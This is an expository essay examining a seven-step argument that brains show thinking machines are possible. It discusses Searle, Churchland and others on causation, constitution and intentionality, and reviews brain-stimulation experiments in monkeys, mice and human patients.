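# Whether thinking brains show that thinking machines are possible

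## The argument and its terms

One argument that machines could think starts from the human brain. The brain produces thought and is a physical mechanism, so at least one mechanism thinks, and it is hard to see why people could never build another. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, applied this argument to digital computers in a 1951 radio talk, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the AI company OpenAI, made much the same argument in a 2025 speech. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) accepted that machines can think and that a built machine might, but denied that running a computer program could ever be enough for thought.

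### The seven steps

1. Processes in the brain cause thought (the *causal premise*).
2. The brain is a machine (the *machine premise*).
3. So some machine thinks.
4. Anything with the brain's relevant causal powers would think, and people could build such a thing (the *duplication premise*).
5. So a thinking artefact is possible in principle.
6. A digital computer with the right program could have those powers (the *computing premise*).
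7. So a thinking computer is possible in principle.

An artefact is anything people have made, and a thing's causal powers are what it can bring about because of its physical make-up and organisation. The "relevant" powers in (4) are those by which the brain produces thought. A copy would not need the brain's other powers, such as its ability to tip a scale.

Steps (1), (2), (4) and (6) are premises, and the other three are conclusions. Deriving (3) from (1) and (2) requires a small extra assumption, that whatever produces thought in this way is itself a thinker. People ordinarily say that the person thinks, not the brain. Searle did not see this as a problem. In an interview with Almond (2009), he described the brain as a machine inside a larger machine, the whole human or animal, and said that both can think.

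Claim (5) does not follow from (3), just as the fact that stars shine does not show that people could build a star. The inference to (5) depends on the duplication premise, and (3) only removes the objection that being a machine is by itself enough to rule out thought. The causal premise also matters to (5), because if the brain did not produce thought, it would lack the relevant powers, and so would a perfect copy of it.

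The duplication premise, (4), makes two claims. The first is that equal powers bring equal results, which is close to a truism if "relevant causal powers" just means the powers that suffice for thought. In the abstract of his 1980 paper, Searle called the converse trivial: any mechanism that can produce mental states about something must have causal powers equal to the brain's. In *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*, a lecture for BBC radio, Searle (1984) compared this to engines. If a petrol engine drives a car at 75 miles an hour, a diesel engine that does the same must have at least an equal power output, whatever its mechanism. The second claim is that people could build a thing with the brain's powers. Whether they could is not a matter of definition, but depends on what the powers turn out to be and which materials can have them.

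### Neurons, synapses and firing patterns

The "processes in the brain" in step (1) are mostly the activity of neurons, cells that pass signals to other neurons, muscles or glands. According to BrainFacts' *The Neuron* (2012), most neurons have a cell body that contains the nucleus, branches called dendrites that receive signals, and a fibre called an axon that carries signals away. Neurons communicate with each other at contact points called synapses.

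At rest, the inside of a neuron is about 70 millivolts below the outside, a difference the cell maintains by regulating its balance of charged atoms. Incoming signals raise or lower the voltage. According to DePaul University's *Key Concepts*, a set of course notes, a rise past the neuron's threshold triggers a nerve impulse, or action potential, in the axon, while a fall makes an impulse less likely. Neuroscientists say that a neuron fires when it produces such an impulse. OpenStax's *How Neurons Communicate* explains that sodium flows into the cell until the inside is briefly more positive than the outside, and a flow of potassium then restores the balance. At the end of the axon, the neuron releases chemicals called neurotransmitters into the synapse, and these act on the next cell. One neuron usually combines signals from many others, as BCcampus' *How Neurons Communicate* notes, so whether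 it fires depends on their recent combined activity.

A firing pattern is the record of which neurons fire, in what order and how often. For a whole human brain, that record would be enormous. The usual estimate is 86 billion neurons. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argued that nobody has properly justified this figure and that estimates run from 61 to 99 billion, while Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended it. None of the argument's seven steps depends on the exact number.

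Searle's favourite illustration of the causal premise was thirst. *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (Searle 1990) describes how a small molecule, angiotensin II, makes certain neurons fire in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, which causes at least some kinds of thirst. A computer, or even a system of water pipes and valves, could reproduce the pattern of this process without its chemistry. Much of the dispute over (6) is about whether the pattern alone would be enough to give such a system the brain's powers.

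### Searle's four questions

Towards the end of the 1980 paper, Searle asks himself a series of questions, including whether a machine could think. He answers yes, because we are such machines. This is step (3), and it requires only a modest notion of a machine, which Searle later defined as a physical system capable of performing certain functions.

*Could an artefact think?* Searle again answers yes, on the condition that people could make a nervous system sufficiently like ours, with neurons, axons, dendrites and the rest. He reasons that whoever duplicates the causes can duplicate the effects. In the radio lecture the example became a machine that matches a human being molecule for molecule. This is step (5), and its condition is the second half of (4), which Searle assumes without argument.

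He was more guarded about artefacts less like us, at least at first. He thought that a different chemistry might also produce thinking, just as something chemically unlike chlorophyll might carry out photosynthesis, and that only investigation could tell. In 1990 he wrote that it might or might not be possible to make a thinking machine out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes. By 2009 he sounded surer, telling Almond that nothing in principle prevented a man-made machine with no biological components from thinking, because human beings are thinking machines. That reason supports (3), but it doesn't show that a machine without biological parts could think, so his caution in 1990 was the better judgement.

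Searle's third yes, to the question "Could a digital computer think?", is deliberately easy to reach. If a digital computer is anything that can correctly be described as carrying out a program, then brains are digital computers, and brains think. Searle told his radio audience that by this standard the pen on his desk was a computer too, with a very boring program that amounts to staying put. In 2009 he gave a narrower reason, that people can add one and one and therefore compute. The question is worded like step (7), but Searle's yes doesn't support (7) as it is meant in the argument, because it repeats (3) with "computer" in place of "machine".

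*Could something think solely by virtue of being a computer with the right program?* Searle answers no to this question, which matches the computing premise (6), that it is the program that gives the computer the brain's powers. He argues that a program consists of rules for handling symbols by their shape, whereas thoughts have content, and handling shapes never supplies content by itself.

A person can accept (5) but not (7) without contradiction. Searle did, and he used the causal premise to support his position: if brains cause thought, and running a program is not enough to cause it, then brains cannot cause it just by running a program. Rejecting (6) removes the support for (7) but does not show that (7) is false. Searle was clearer about this than some of his readers. He wrote in 1990 that he had not tried to prove that a computer cannot think, and in 2009 he accepted that a machine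 might be running a program and also be thinking for some other reason. His view allows that a silicon computer could think because its physical make-up happened to give it the right powers, not because of its program.

One of these questions can easily turn into another. Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, recounted that by the early 1950s researchers had replaced the vague question in the title with a more manageable one, whether a machine could think if it manipulated physical symbols according to rules. Paul and Patricia Churchland, philosophers who were answering Searle in the same issue of *Scientific American*, considered the new question an improvement. Searle considered it a completely different question, about abstract programs rather than what physical systems can cause. The Churchlands expected little consciousness from classical AI, which is built on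 explicit rules for symbols, but thought that systems that mimic the brain might have it. Whether such a system would be a case of (7) or only of (5) depends on whether its powers came from its program or its physical build.

### What "thinking" can mean

The verb "think" appears, openly or not, in every step except (2), and it has at least three senses that bear on the argument.

Thinking can mean performing intelligently, such as by calculating, playing chess or answering questions. Turing had something like this in mind in 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he proposed that a computer that can pass for human in an online chat should count as intelligent. Thinking can also mean being in states that are about something, as a belief about Paris is about Paris. Philosophers call this property intentionality. What a thought is about need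 not exist, since people can think about Harry Potter as well as Manhattan. In a third sense, thinking is a kind of conscious experience, so there is something it is like to be a system that thinks.

Something can have one of these without another. Searle's desk adding machine could calculate, but its figures meant something only to the person who used it, so it performed without intentionality. Undirected anxiety, another of his examples, is an experience that is not about anything. Whether there can be intentionality without experience is more disputed. A person in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France, which seems to be an example, but Searle's later accounts tie meaning closely to consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that those who reject this tie could hold that running a program creates understanding without consciousness, or that a robot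 might have about as much consciousness as a dog but understand no language.

Searle's verdict on (7) depends on what "thinking" means. If it means performance, he did not object to (7), and in 2009 he said a machine could in principle behave exactly like a human being and have no mental life. His 1980 denial concerned understanding and intentionality. In the 2009 interview he used "thinking" to mean conscious thought, and by 2010 he was stating his 1980 conclusion as one about consciousness as well, a shift that the 1980 argument does not directly support.

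The argument works only if "thinking" has the same meaning in all seven steps. Suppose a doctor finds that damage to part of the brain leaves a patient unable to do sums. This is evidence for (1) if "thinking" means performance. Someone who then reads (5) as a claim about machines with experiences has switched meanings, and needs separate evidence that the brain causes experience too.

### What "possible" can mean

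The phrase "possible in principle" in (5) and (7) is similarly loose. In the weakest sense, a thing is possible if its description contains no contradiction; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a proposition logically possible if and only if it is consistent with the laws of logic. A spaceship that outruns light is possible in this sense, but a married bachelor is not. A stricter sense requires that the laws of nature allow the thing, which rules out the spaceship. The strictest requires that someone could achieve it with the means available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) gives the example that one cannot get from London to New York in under an hour, simply because nobody has yet built a plane that fast.

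Philosophers disagree about whether the laws of nature could have been different. Necessitarians hold that they could not, so a ship that travels faster than light is absolutely impossible, not just impossible under the physics we happen to have. Even they can grant that the description of such a ship contains no contradiction, which is all that the weakest standard of possibility requires.

(5) and (7) are best read as claims about what the laws of nature allow. If they required only freedom from contradiction, one could hope to establish (5) without any facts about brains. If they required that we could do it with available means, an artificial copy of a human nervous system would fail the test because nobody can make one, even if such a copy would think. Brains are evidence about what the laws of nature allow, because the laws allow whatever exists. So if (3) is true, the laws allow a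 machine to think, but it remains open whether they allow people to make one.

Searle used "in principle" in two senses. When he said in 1984 that a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being could in principle think, he was relying on the regular connection between causes and effects, which is a matter of natural law. He made a much weaker claim in 2009, when he said that a mindless machine could in principle behave just like a person. He meant that one can easily imagine such a machine and cannot rule it out in advance, and he added that it was perhaps impossible in practice.

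## What it means to say that the brain causes thought

The word "cause" in the causal premise can mean several different relations, and some support the argument's later steps better than others. Pain is a useful example for telling them apart, because physiologists understand its pathway fairly well and it is plainly a conscious state.

Searle (1986), in *Minds, Brains and Science*, traced that pathway as physiologists then understood it. Suppose a pin pricks someone's finger. Nerve endings in the skin fire, and fibres that specialise in pricking sensations carry the signal to the spinal cord. The signal travels up the spine to the thalamus, deep in the brain, and on to the somatosensory cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that deals with touch. Neurons in both places fire, and the person feels a sharp pain. How is this firing in the brain related to the pain?

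### Five possible relations

The firing might cause the pain as one event causes a later one. The pinprick certainly causes the firing in the cortex this way, since the nerve endings fire first and the cortex fires a fraction of a second later, in a different place. If the firing causes the pain in the same way, the pain is a separate event that follows the firing, as a bang follows an explosion.

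Alternatively, the pain might consist of the firing, as a traffic jam consists of cars. Philosophers call this relation constitution. The jam exists as soon as the cars are standing nose to tail, and it is not a separate thing that they produce. Different cars can make up tomorrow's jam, and a different sort of activity might likewise make up a pain in another person or species.

Identity is stricter. If the pain *is* the firing, then "pain" and "firing" are two names for one thing, and whatever is true of one is true of the other. Identity also holds in both directions, unlike the relation between cars and the traffic jam they make up. If pain in general is identical with a certain kind of neural firing, a creature without that kind of firing never feels pain, whatever else goes on inside it.

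Introspection can't refute the claim that John's pain is identical to his neural firing. He knows the pain by introspection and doesn't know the firing that way, but how somebody knows about a thing is not a property of the thing itself. Paul Churchland made this point in 1994, when he reviewed Searle's book *The Rediscovery of the Mind* for the London Review of Books. John may know aspirin as a pain reliever and not know acetylsalicylic acid as one, yet aspirin is acetylsalicylic acid. Searle had said that his own point was about what exists, not about how we know it, and that the felt character of a pain is a different feature from any pattern of firing. Churchland replied that this assumes what is in dispute. The claim that the pain and the firing are identical is still a hypothesis that needs evidence in its favour.

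Two things can also go together when neither causes or makes up the other. The person with the pricked finger may cry out in pain, but the pain does not depend on the cry. Neuroscientists who look for the "neural correlates of consciousness" chose the word "correlates" to be cautious. Closer To Truth's *Owen's Mind-Body Powers* quotes the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who recalled that he and Francis Crick used the term to stay neutral between dualism and physicalism, the view that everything is physical.

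Kozuch and Kriegel argue in *Correlation, causation, constitution* that a correlation between brain activity and an experience is weaker evidence than it seems that the activity is the basis of the experience. They discuss an experiment in which Tong, Nakayama and colleagues showed a face to one of a volunteer's eyes and a house to the other, which makes people see the two alternately. A brain area that specialises in faces was more active when the volunteers saw the face, and one that specialises in places was more active when they saw the house. But some other system might follow the experience just as closely and be its real basis. Kozuch and Kriegel put more weight on mismatches between brain activity and experience. Zeki recorded from cells in the primary visual cortex of monkeys that were looking at coloured rectangles under red light. A tan patch still looks tan under such light, but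 cells that prefer red fired more in response to it. If the basis of an experience must match it in content, this mismatch rules out those cells as the basis of the monkey's colour experience.

Finally, a law of nature might connect the firing with the pain. Whenever the firing occurred, the pain would have to occur too, though it would be neither identical with the firing nor made up of it. Kozuch and Kriegel call this kind of necessity "natural necessity". The philosopher David Chalmers holds a view of this sort, naturalistic dualism, on which experience is not physical but depends on the physical world through laws of nature. Such a law could connect the firing and the pain at the same instant. Many dualists would call this causation, and ordinary usage allows this.

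### Changing the firing to see whether the pain changes

To find out whether X causes Y, one can change X, leave everything else alone, and see whether Y changes. Interventionist theories define causation by this test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses two of them, by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward. In Woodward's version, X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while all the other variables stay fixed. In Pearl's notation, the basic idea is that for some pair of values x₁ and x₂:

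P(Y | do(X = x₁)) ≠ P(Y | do(X = x₂))

The word "do" means that somebody sets the value of X rather than just observing it. The intervention must not affect Y except through X.

This test separates causes from mere correlates. If someone gags the person with the pricked finger, the cry stops but the pain goes on, so the cry does not cause the pain. But anaesthetics and electrodes can alter the central firing, and pains come and go accordingly, so the firing does make a difference to the pain.

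Stopping the firing would also stop the pain if the pain consisted of the firing. Removing the cars removes a traffic jam, even though the cars don't cause the jam the way an accident further up the road does. So we can't use this test alone to determine whether the firing causes the pain or the pain consists of the firing.

The philosopher Carl Craver proposed that what a part does helps make up what the whole does if experimenters can change each by changing the other. In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, Baumgartner and Gebharter illustrate this with the mimosa, a plant that moves when someone touches it. Potassium flows out of certain cells, the pressure in them drops, and their tissue collapses. Blocking the potassium channels with a chemical affects the movement, and setting off the movement with a touch affects the cells. By Craver's criterion, the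 release of potassium is part of what the movement consists of. The central firing would likewise be part of what the pain consists of if we could change each by changing the other.

Baumgartner and Gebharter found a problem with combining this criterion with Woodward's theory. A whole cannot change unless something in its make-up changes too, so whatever alters the plant's movement must also alter the cells directly, rather than through the movement. Philosophers call such an intervention fat-handed. If fat-handed interventions don't count, nobody can intervene on a whole with respect to its parts, and the criterion never identifies a case of constitution. If they do count, the parts and the whole satisfy the definition of cause and effect, which would make constitution a form of causation, a view most philosophers in this field reject. Baumgartner and Gebharter amended the interventionist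 theory to avoid both results, but found that mutual manipulation alone then gave no evidence of constitution. They proposed using fat-handedness as additional evidence, arguing that when it accompanies mutual manipulation, the best explanation is that the parts make up the whole.

That clue may work for plants, but it is weaker for pain, because a dualist who believes in an instantaneous law connecting firing with pain also expects that nobody can change a pain without changing the firing. Other common signs of constitution are that the parts lie within the whole and exist at the same time as it does. The dualist can agree that the firing and the pain occur at the same time, but the two sides disagree in part about whether the pain is located in the brain at all.

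*The correlation/constitution distinction problem*, a review of methods that record, stimulate or inhibit brain activity, argues that no empirical strategy can separate the correlates of consciousness from what constitutes it. This is too pessimistic about some correlates. For example, a gagged person can still feel pain, so crying out is not part of the pain. But the claim is plausible for the correlates that such tests can't rule out. If it is right about those, experiments can show that pain depends on the brain, but not whether brain activity constitutes pain or is linked to it by a law of nature, as a dualist could hold.

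### Searle's "caused by" and "realised in"

Searle thought the brain could both cause a mental state and constitute it. On his view, processes in the brain cause a pain, and the pain is also "realised in" the brain, meaning that it is a feature of the same system whose elements cause it.

He took his model from physics. A table is solid because its molecules vibrate within a lattice. According to Searle, their behaviour causes the solidity, which is a feature of the whole table. No single molecule is solid, just as no single neuron is in pain. The solidity also has effects of its own, since a hammer drives in a nail because it is solid, and one made of butter would be useless. This is true even though one could also describe the event molecule by molecule. Searle thought that an intention to raise one's arm moves the arm in the same way, and that a description in terms of neurons and muscle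 fibres is another true account of the same events.

The formula was Searle's way of avoiding dualism. In *How to study consciousness scientifically*, Searle (1998) argued that some causes act at the same time as their effects, as gravity does when it presses a table against the floor. If every cause and effect were two separate events, like one billiard ball striking another, a pain caused by brain processes would have to be separate from those processes, and people would be tempted to put it in a non-physical realm. In *Why I am not a property dualist* (2012), he called the brain's way of causing the mind "bottom up", because lower-level elements, presumably neurons and synapses, cause features of the whole system.

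### Whether parts cause what they make up

Churchland objected that Searle's examples do not show parts causing wholes. Compressing a gas causes its temperature to rise, but the temperature consists in the average energy of the moving molecules and is not an effect of that energy. Likewise, removing energy from water causes ice to form, but the ice's solidity consists in the bonds between its molecules. Churchland compared Searle's account to a microwave cookbook's explanation that microwaves make molecules vibrate, the vibration creates friction, and the friction creates heat. The vibration already is the heat, so it does not produce heat as a further effect.

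Rapaport (1988), in *To Think or Not to Think*, reached a similar conclusion, though he was more sympathetic to the idea of thinking computers. He wrote that the relation between a table's lattice and its solidity is "not a causal one in any sense" and is more like the relation between two descriptions of one event. He also thought that Searle had left out a level. A performance of *Hamlet* involves the character, the actor Laurence Olivier, and Olivier-playing-Hamlet. Similarly, pain involves an abstract kind of state, neurons, and the particular pain that the neurons implement. Rapaport held that ordinary physical causation occurs only among events at the lowest level. Searle's claim that neurons cause a pain is about the relation between the neurons and the pain they implement, and Rapaport argued that this relation is not ordinary physical causation.

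A dualist can make the same objection, and Bryan Caplan, then a student, did so in *Solving the Mind-Body Problem* (1992). He argued that liquidity is simply a feature of the water molecules, and that nothing can be both caused by a thing and a feature of it. Searle therefore had to give up either the claim that the brain causes the mind or the claim that the mind is a feature of the brain. Churchland would have him give up the first. Caplan thought it obvious that brains cause minds, so he gave up the second and concluded that the mind is a separate entity. The objection therefore does not favour materialism by itself.

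Gravity is a poor answer to all three critics. It shows that a cause can act at the same time as its effect, but the Earth and the table are separate things, and the critics object to causes that are *not* separate from their effects. Solidity would be the right sort of example if it were clearly a case of causation. Searle admitted that one could define solidity either as the lattice, which causes resistance to pressure, or as the resistance, which the lattice causes. He considered this a choice of words. He did not allow the same choice for pain, because a definition that left out how a pain feels would leave out the reason we have the word. Critics have taken this as a sign that he was closer to dualism than he thought. Sepetyi (2019), in *John Searle's Naturalism as a Hybrid (Property-Substance) Version of Naturalistic Psychophysical Dualism*, argues that Searle's view hardly differs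 from a form of dualism in which mental properties are real but have no effects. Searle replied to this kind of charge that the difference between pain and heat lies in our definitions, not in the facts.

Searle can have most of what he wanted without the disputed kind of causation. Rapaport noticed that in one careful passage Searle said that the *behaviour* of the brain's elements causes mental processes, and that the *structure* made up of those elements realises them. What causes a pain and what realises it need not be the same thing at the same moment. The pinprick and the signals in the spinal cord cause the central firing in the ordinary way, from earlier to later, and the central firing may then make up the pain. Processes in the nervous system would then cause the pain, and the pain would be a state of the brain, but the firing would not have to cause the pain it makes up. *Why there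 isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* similarly proposes that, in the sciences generally, fat-handed interventions account for the connection between levels without any causation from one level to another.

This change does not weaken the argument for thinking machines. If a pain consists of activity in a physical system, it is clearer that the system is in pain than if the system merely produced a pain somewhere.

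### Brain, body and surroundings

Searle argued that events inside the central nervous system, which he counted as "the brain" for this purpose, are sufficient to cause pain and not just part of the cause. People can feel pain in a limb they have lost, so a pain in the foot doesn't require a foot. He argued that the right events in the brain would produce the experience without any outside stimulus, and that no outside stimulus would produce an experience if nothing happened in the brain.

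Brain activity is sufficient for thought only while other conditions hold, such as a supply of blood and oxygen. Researchers commonly deal with this by looking for the *smallest* neural system whose activity is sufficient for a given experience. Kozuch and Kriegel explain that Chalmers included this requirement in his definition of a neural correlate because any larger system that contains a sufficient one is trivially sufficient too. Without it, the whole nervous system would qualify.

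The philosophers Alva Noë and Evan Thompson question the assumption that activity in part of the brain, or even all of it, is enough for experience. They criticize the search for neural systems whose content matches the content of experience, which is the approach behind the experiment with faces and houses. A cell in the visual cortex responds to something like an edge or a patch of light in one small part of the scene. A person looking round a room sees objects against a background, from a point of view, and can move to see more of them. Noë and Thompson think that perception has these features because a whole animal perceives by exploring its surroundings, and that no neural response has content of that kind.

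The criticism of matching is stronger than the conclusion about the brain. A cause does not have to resemble its effect, and molecules do not have to be solid to make up a solid table. So even if no pattern of neural firing matches what a person sees, the firing might still be enough for the person to see it.

Dreams are a counterexample to the view that experience requires an active exchange with the surroundings. A dreamer lies almost still with closed eyes and can nevertheless see a street, hear voices and feel afraid. Searle counted dreams as a form of consciousness, though he noted that they differ from waking states in many respects. Patients with locked-in syndrome are another counterexample, since they are awake and aware but almost completely paralysed, and many can communicate only by moving their eyes. A dreamer has little input from the senses, while a locked-in patient may see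 and hear normally but can hardly act.

Noë and Thompson's side can reply that the dreaming brain still belongs to a living body with a heartbeat and hormones, and that it learned to produce dreams of streets through years of looking at them. The locked-in patient has a similar history. So neither case shows that a brain that had never had a body could have experiences. But both make it hard to argue that an experience consists of exploring the world at that moment, and they support the weaker claim that the brain can produce *some* experiences for a while with very little help.

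A brain's surroundings may matter more for intentionality than for pain. Jerry Fodor, another American philosopher, objected to Searle that it is easier to explain why a thought is about a tree by its causal connections with trees than by the hydrocarbons it is made of. If Fodor was right, the brain could contain everything needed for pain but not everything needed to make a belief be about Paris. A builder who copied only the brain's powers might then also have to give the copy a history, or at least some contact with the world, for it to have such beliefs.

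### What does the thinking

The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker raise a different objection, that it makes no sense to say that a brain thinks, feels pain or is conscious. Borrowing a remark from Aristotle, they write that one might as well say that the brain weaves or builds. People weave and build, and people and other animals think and feel. They need brains to do these things, but it does not follow that their brains do them.

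The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who disagreed with Bennett and Hacker, had written in 1969 that being in pain is not a property of the brain, because pains are "non-mechanical" and brain processes are essentially mechanical. Bennett and Hacker denied that this was their point. They held that pain belongs to the animal and not to one of its organs, which leaves open whether the animal is a machine. Dennett's reason would threaten the argument more, because if pains were non-mechanical in every sense, it would be hard to see how a machine could have one.

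Searle, who held that the brain and the whole person can both think, would have rejected their claim. Part of the disagreement is about how to use words, but step (3) has a problem whoever is right about that. It relies on the extra assumption that whatever produces thought also thinks, and the cause of a mental state need not be what has that state. For example, angiotensin II causes thirst though no molecule is thirsty, and the pin causes pain without feeling any. Step (3) follows only if the thinker is a machine, and showing that a machine causes thought is not enough to establish this.

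The simplest way to repair the argument is to replace the brain with the human organism. Human beings think, so if a human being is a machine, some machine thinks. Bennett and Hacker accept that human beings think, and Searle accepted both that we think and that we are machines. Noë and Thompson's objection does not affect this version, which is about the whole animal.

The repaired argument reaches (3) without mentioning causes, but the causal premise is still useful, and (5) depends on it. Someone who believes that a person is a body together with an immaterial soul will agree that people think but deny that a person is a machine. Evidence that a person's thinking consists of physical processes would count against that view.

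### The dualist who accepts the causal premise

Whether the argument fails under dualism depends on what the dualist says about the connection between mind and brain. On Caplan's view, the mind is neither physical nor a feature of the brain, but it cannot exist without a brain, as a building cannot stand without its foundation. He suggested that it may be a brute fact, needing no further explanation, that a working brain comes with a mind.

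That suggestion does not refer to how the brain came to exist. If, by law, a certain kind of neural activity always comes with a mind, people who built a brain with that activity would bring about a mind too, though they would not have made the mind out of parts. Naturalistic dualists like Chalmers can also accept this, and in their view the built organism itself would have the experiences, as non-physical properties. On Caplan's version, one might insist that, strictly speaking, the new mind thinks and the built brain only sustains it. In that case (5) would be true of the mind but not of the machine.

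A dualist could block (5) altogether by holding that only naturally grown brains fall under the law, or that each mind comes from something other than the brain, such as an act of God. But neither claim follows from the mind being non-physical.

If human organisms are machines in the physical sense and the duplication premise is true, the readings of "cause" have these consequences:

| How the brain relates to thought | (3) Some machine thinks | (5) A thinking artefact is possible | (7) A thinking computer is possible |
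|---|---|---|---|
| Brain events cause separate, later mental events | Only if those mental events belong to the organism | Yes, in the sense that a copy of the causes would produce thought | Open: a program would have to supply the same causes |
| Brain activity makes up thought | Yes | Yes | Open: it depends on what else can make up thought |
| Thought is identical with a kind of neural firing | Yes | Yes, if the artefact has that kind of firing | No, unless the computer has that kind of firing |
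| Brain activity only correlates with thought | No support | No support: a copy of the activity might leave out what produces thought | No support |
| A law connects brain activity with non-physical mental states (dualism) | Yes, if those states belong to the organism; no, if they belong to a separate mind | Built minds are possible if the law covers built brains | Open: it depends on whether the law concerns organisation or living cells |
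| The whole organism in its surroundings produces thought | Yes | Yes, but the artefact may need a body and surroundings | Open, and a program alone would not be enough |

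## Experiments in which changing the brain changes the mind

The causal premise needs evidence that altering the brain alters the mind, however brain activity and thought are related. Brain scans are not the best source of this evidence. Functional MRI, the most familiar kind, measures changes in blood oxygen, which only indirectly reflect the firing of neurons. Cicmil and Krug explain in *Playing the electric light orchestra* (2015) that it is also too coarse to pick out small groups of cells.

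Even an electrode that records single neurons only finds activity that accompanies an experience. To find out whether the activity matters to the experience, researchers have to change it. Cicmil and Krug give an example of activity that seems to play no part in what people see. The two eyes receive slightly different images, and the brain uses the differences to judge depth. If a pattern of dots is shown so that the dots that look black to one eye look white to the other, neurons in the visual cortex still respond consistently to the differences, but the viewer sees no coherent depth.

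### Monkeys that judge motion

Some of the clearest results come from area MT, a region of the monkey's visual cortex. More than 90 per cent of its neurons each respond best to motion in a particular direction, which is usually the same for neighbouring neurons.

*Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes experiments with rhesus monkeys trained to watch a patch of moving dots. Some of the dots moved together in one of two opposite directions, while the rest appeared at random places. The monkey then looked at one of two lights to indicate that direction, and got a drink if it was right. The task was harder when fewer dots moved together.

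The team first used a toxin to damage part of MT on one side of a monkey's brain. The next day, the monkey needed three to eight times as many dots moving together to do as well as before, but only in the half of the visual field that the damaged side serves. It could still judge the orientation of faint, stationary stripes as well as before. With daily practice, it recovered within a week. Another monkey, which lost the whole of MT on one side, never recovered completely.

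These lesions show that MT contributes to judging motion, but not what it contributes. It might only have kept active some other area that supplies the signals about direction. To test this, the researchers placed an electrode among MT neurons that preferred the same direction and, on a random half of the trials, passed a weak current through it while the monkey watched the dots. If those neurons supply the signal, the current should add to it and make the monkey more likely to choose their preferred direction, whether or not that is the right answer.

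They tried this at 62 sites in three monkeys. The current significantly changed the monkeys' judgements at 30 sites, and at 29 of those the judgements shifted towards the direction the neurons preferred. If each shift had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of 29 or more going in the preferred direction would have been about 1 in 35 million. In one experiment, the current had as much influence as making another 20 per cent of the dots move in the preferred direction.

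The current could not have produced these results by pushing the monkey's eyes in one particular direction, because the lights were in different positions at different sites. It also had little or no effect when the dots were in a part of the visual field to which the stimulated neurons did not respond. Its effect was so local that at two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart, where the neurons preferred opposite directions, it biased the monkey's choices in opposite directions.

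Researchers have since used the method to study depth as well as motion. *Perceptual "Read-Out" of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* reports that, across 102 stimulation sites in three monkeys, the size of the effect depended on how strongly the neurons were also tuned to depth. In *A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions*, two monkeys judged which way a cylinder made of dots was rotating. The answer depends on which dots seem nearer, so the task requires information about both motion and depth. Stimulation biased the monkeys' judgements towards the combination of motion and depth that the neurons responded to most strongly.

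These experiments are good evidence that the brain causes thinking in the sense of performance, but weaker evidence about experience. A monkey would make the same choices whether it saw more dots moving to the left or only became more inclined to look at the left-hand light.

### Mice that respond to stripes in the dark

An electric current activates whichever neurons are near the electrode. Optogenetics is more selective. Researchers give neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein and can then make chosen cells fire by shining light on them.

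In *Cortical layer–specific critical dynamics triggering perception* (2019), Marshel and colleagues used this method to imitate the effect of a picture. According to Zimmer's (2019) account in the *New York Times*, the researchers trained mice to lick a pipe only when they saw vertical stripes. They watched thousands of neurons in the visual cortex to see which responded to vertical stripes and which to horizontal ones, and chose a few dozen of each. When they activated the matching neurons while a mouse was looking at stripes, it recognised the stripes better. When they turned off the monitor and used only the light, the mice still responded correctly to whichever set of neurons was switched on.

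This imitates a natural cause of seeing more closely than the current in the monkeys' brains, which only added to a real display. The stimulated neurons also activated many related neurons, and the overall pattern Marshel and colleagues recorded resembled the brain's normal response to stripes and predicted what the mouse would do. So the few dozen neurons are best thought of as a trigger, and the experiment doesn't show that they are enough for perception by themselves.

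The mice couldn't report whether they saw stripes. Because they had already experienced the light together with real stripes, they might have learned to treat some odd new sensation as a signal to lick. This is less likely because the activity resembled normal activity and spread through the network even without training in the task, although training strengthened the spread.

The effect of the same stimulation also varies with the animal's state, such as how alert it is, and with what it is sensing at the time, according to *The influence of cortical activity on perception depends on behavioral state*.

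### People who describe what they experience

People can describe what they experience when researchers stimulate their brains. Opening a healthy person's skull for this purpose would be unethical, so researchers work with patients who need brain surgery for epilepsy or tumours, and with blind volunteers who test visual implants.

In a review of this work, Cicmil and Krug report that stimulating the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, reliably makes people see small spots of light. One person described a spot as "like a star in the sky". Each spot's position depends on where the electrode is, as maps of the visual cortex predict, and the spot moves when the person's eyes move. Some of the people who saw spots were blind, so seeing them does not require working eyes.

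Researchers have sometimes found that stimulating cells produces an experience of what those cells respond to most strongly. One patient with epilepsy had an electrode over a region that responds to colour. When the researchers turned on the current, the patient saw a "blue, purple colour". When they later used the same electrode to record responses to different colours, blue-purple produced the strongest response. This is only one patient, but unlike the monkeys, which could only choose between two lights, the patient could describe the experience.

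More complicated experiences are harder to produce. Researchers can currently make a patient see a spot of light on demand, but not a chosen face. In one study, stimulating areas that respond to faces made patients hallucinate faces or lose the ability to name familiar ones at about two-thirds of the sites. In another, stimulating the best-known face area produced either nothing or a simple spot of light. Cicmil and Krug suggest that patients' brains may differ, or that researchers do not yet understand well enough how a current at the surface affects the tissue below.

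Spots of light and patches of colour are experiences, but intentions and beliefs are better tests of whether stimulation can produce intentionality.

In *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans* (2009), Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues stimulated the brains of seven patients who were awake during surgery. Stimulating the right parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, made patients feel a strong desire to move their left hand, arm or foot. Stimulating the left parietal cortex made them want to move their lips and talk. With a stronger current, patients believed they had moved, although sensors detected no muscle activity.

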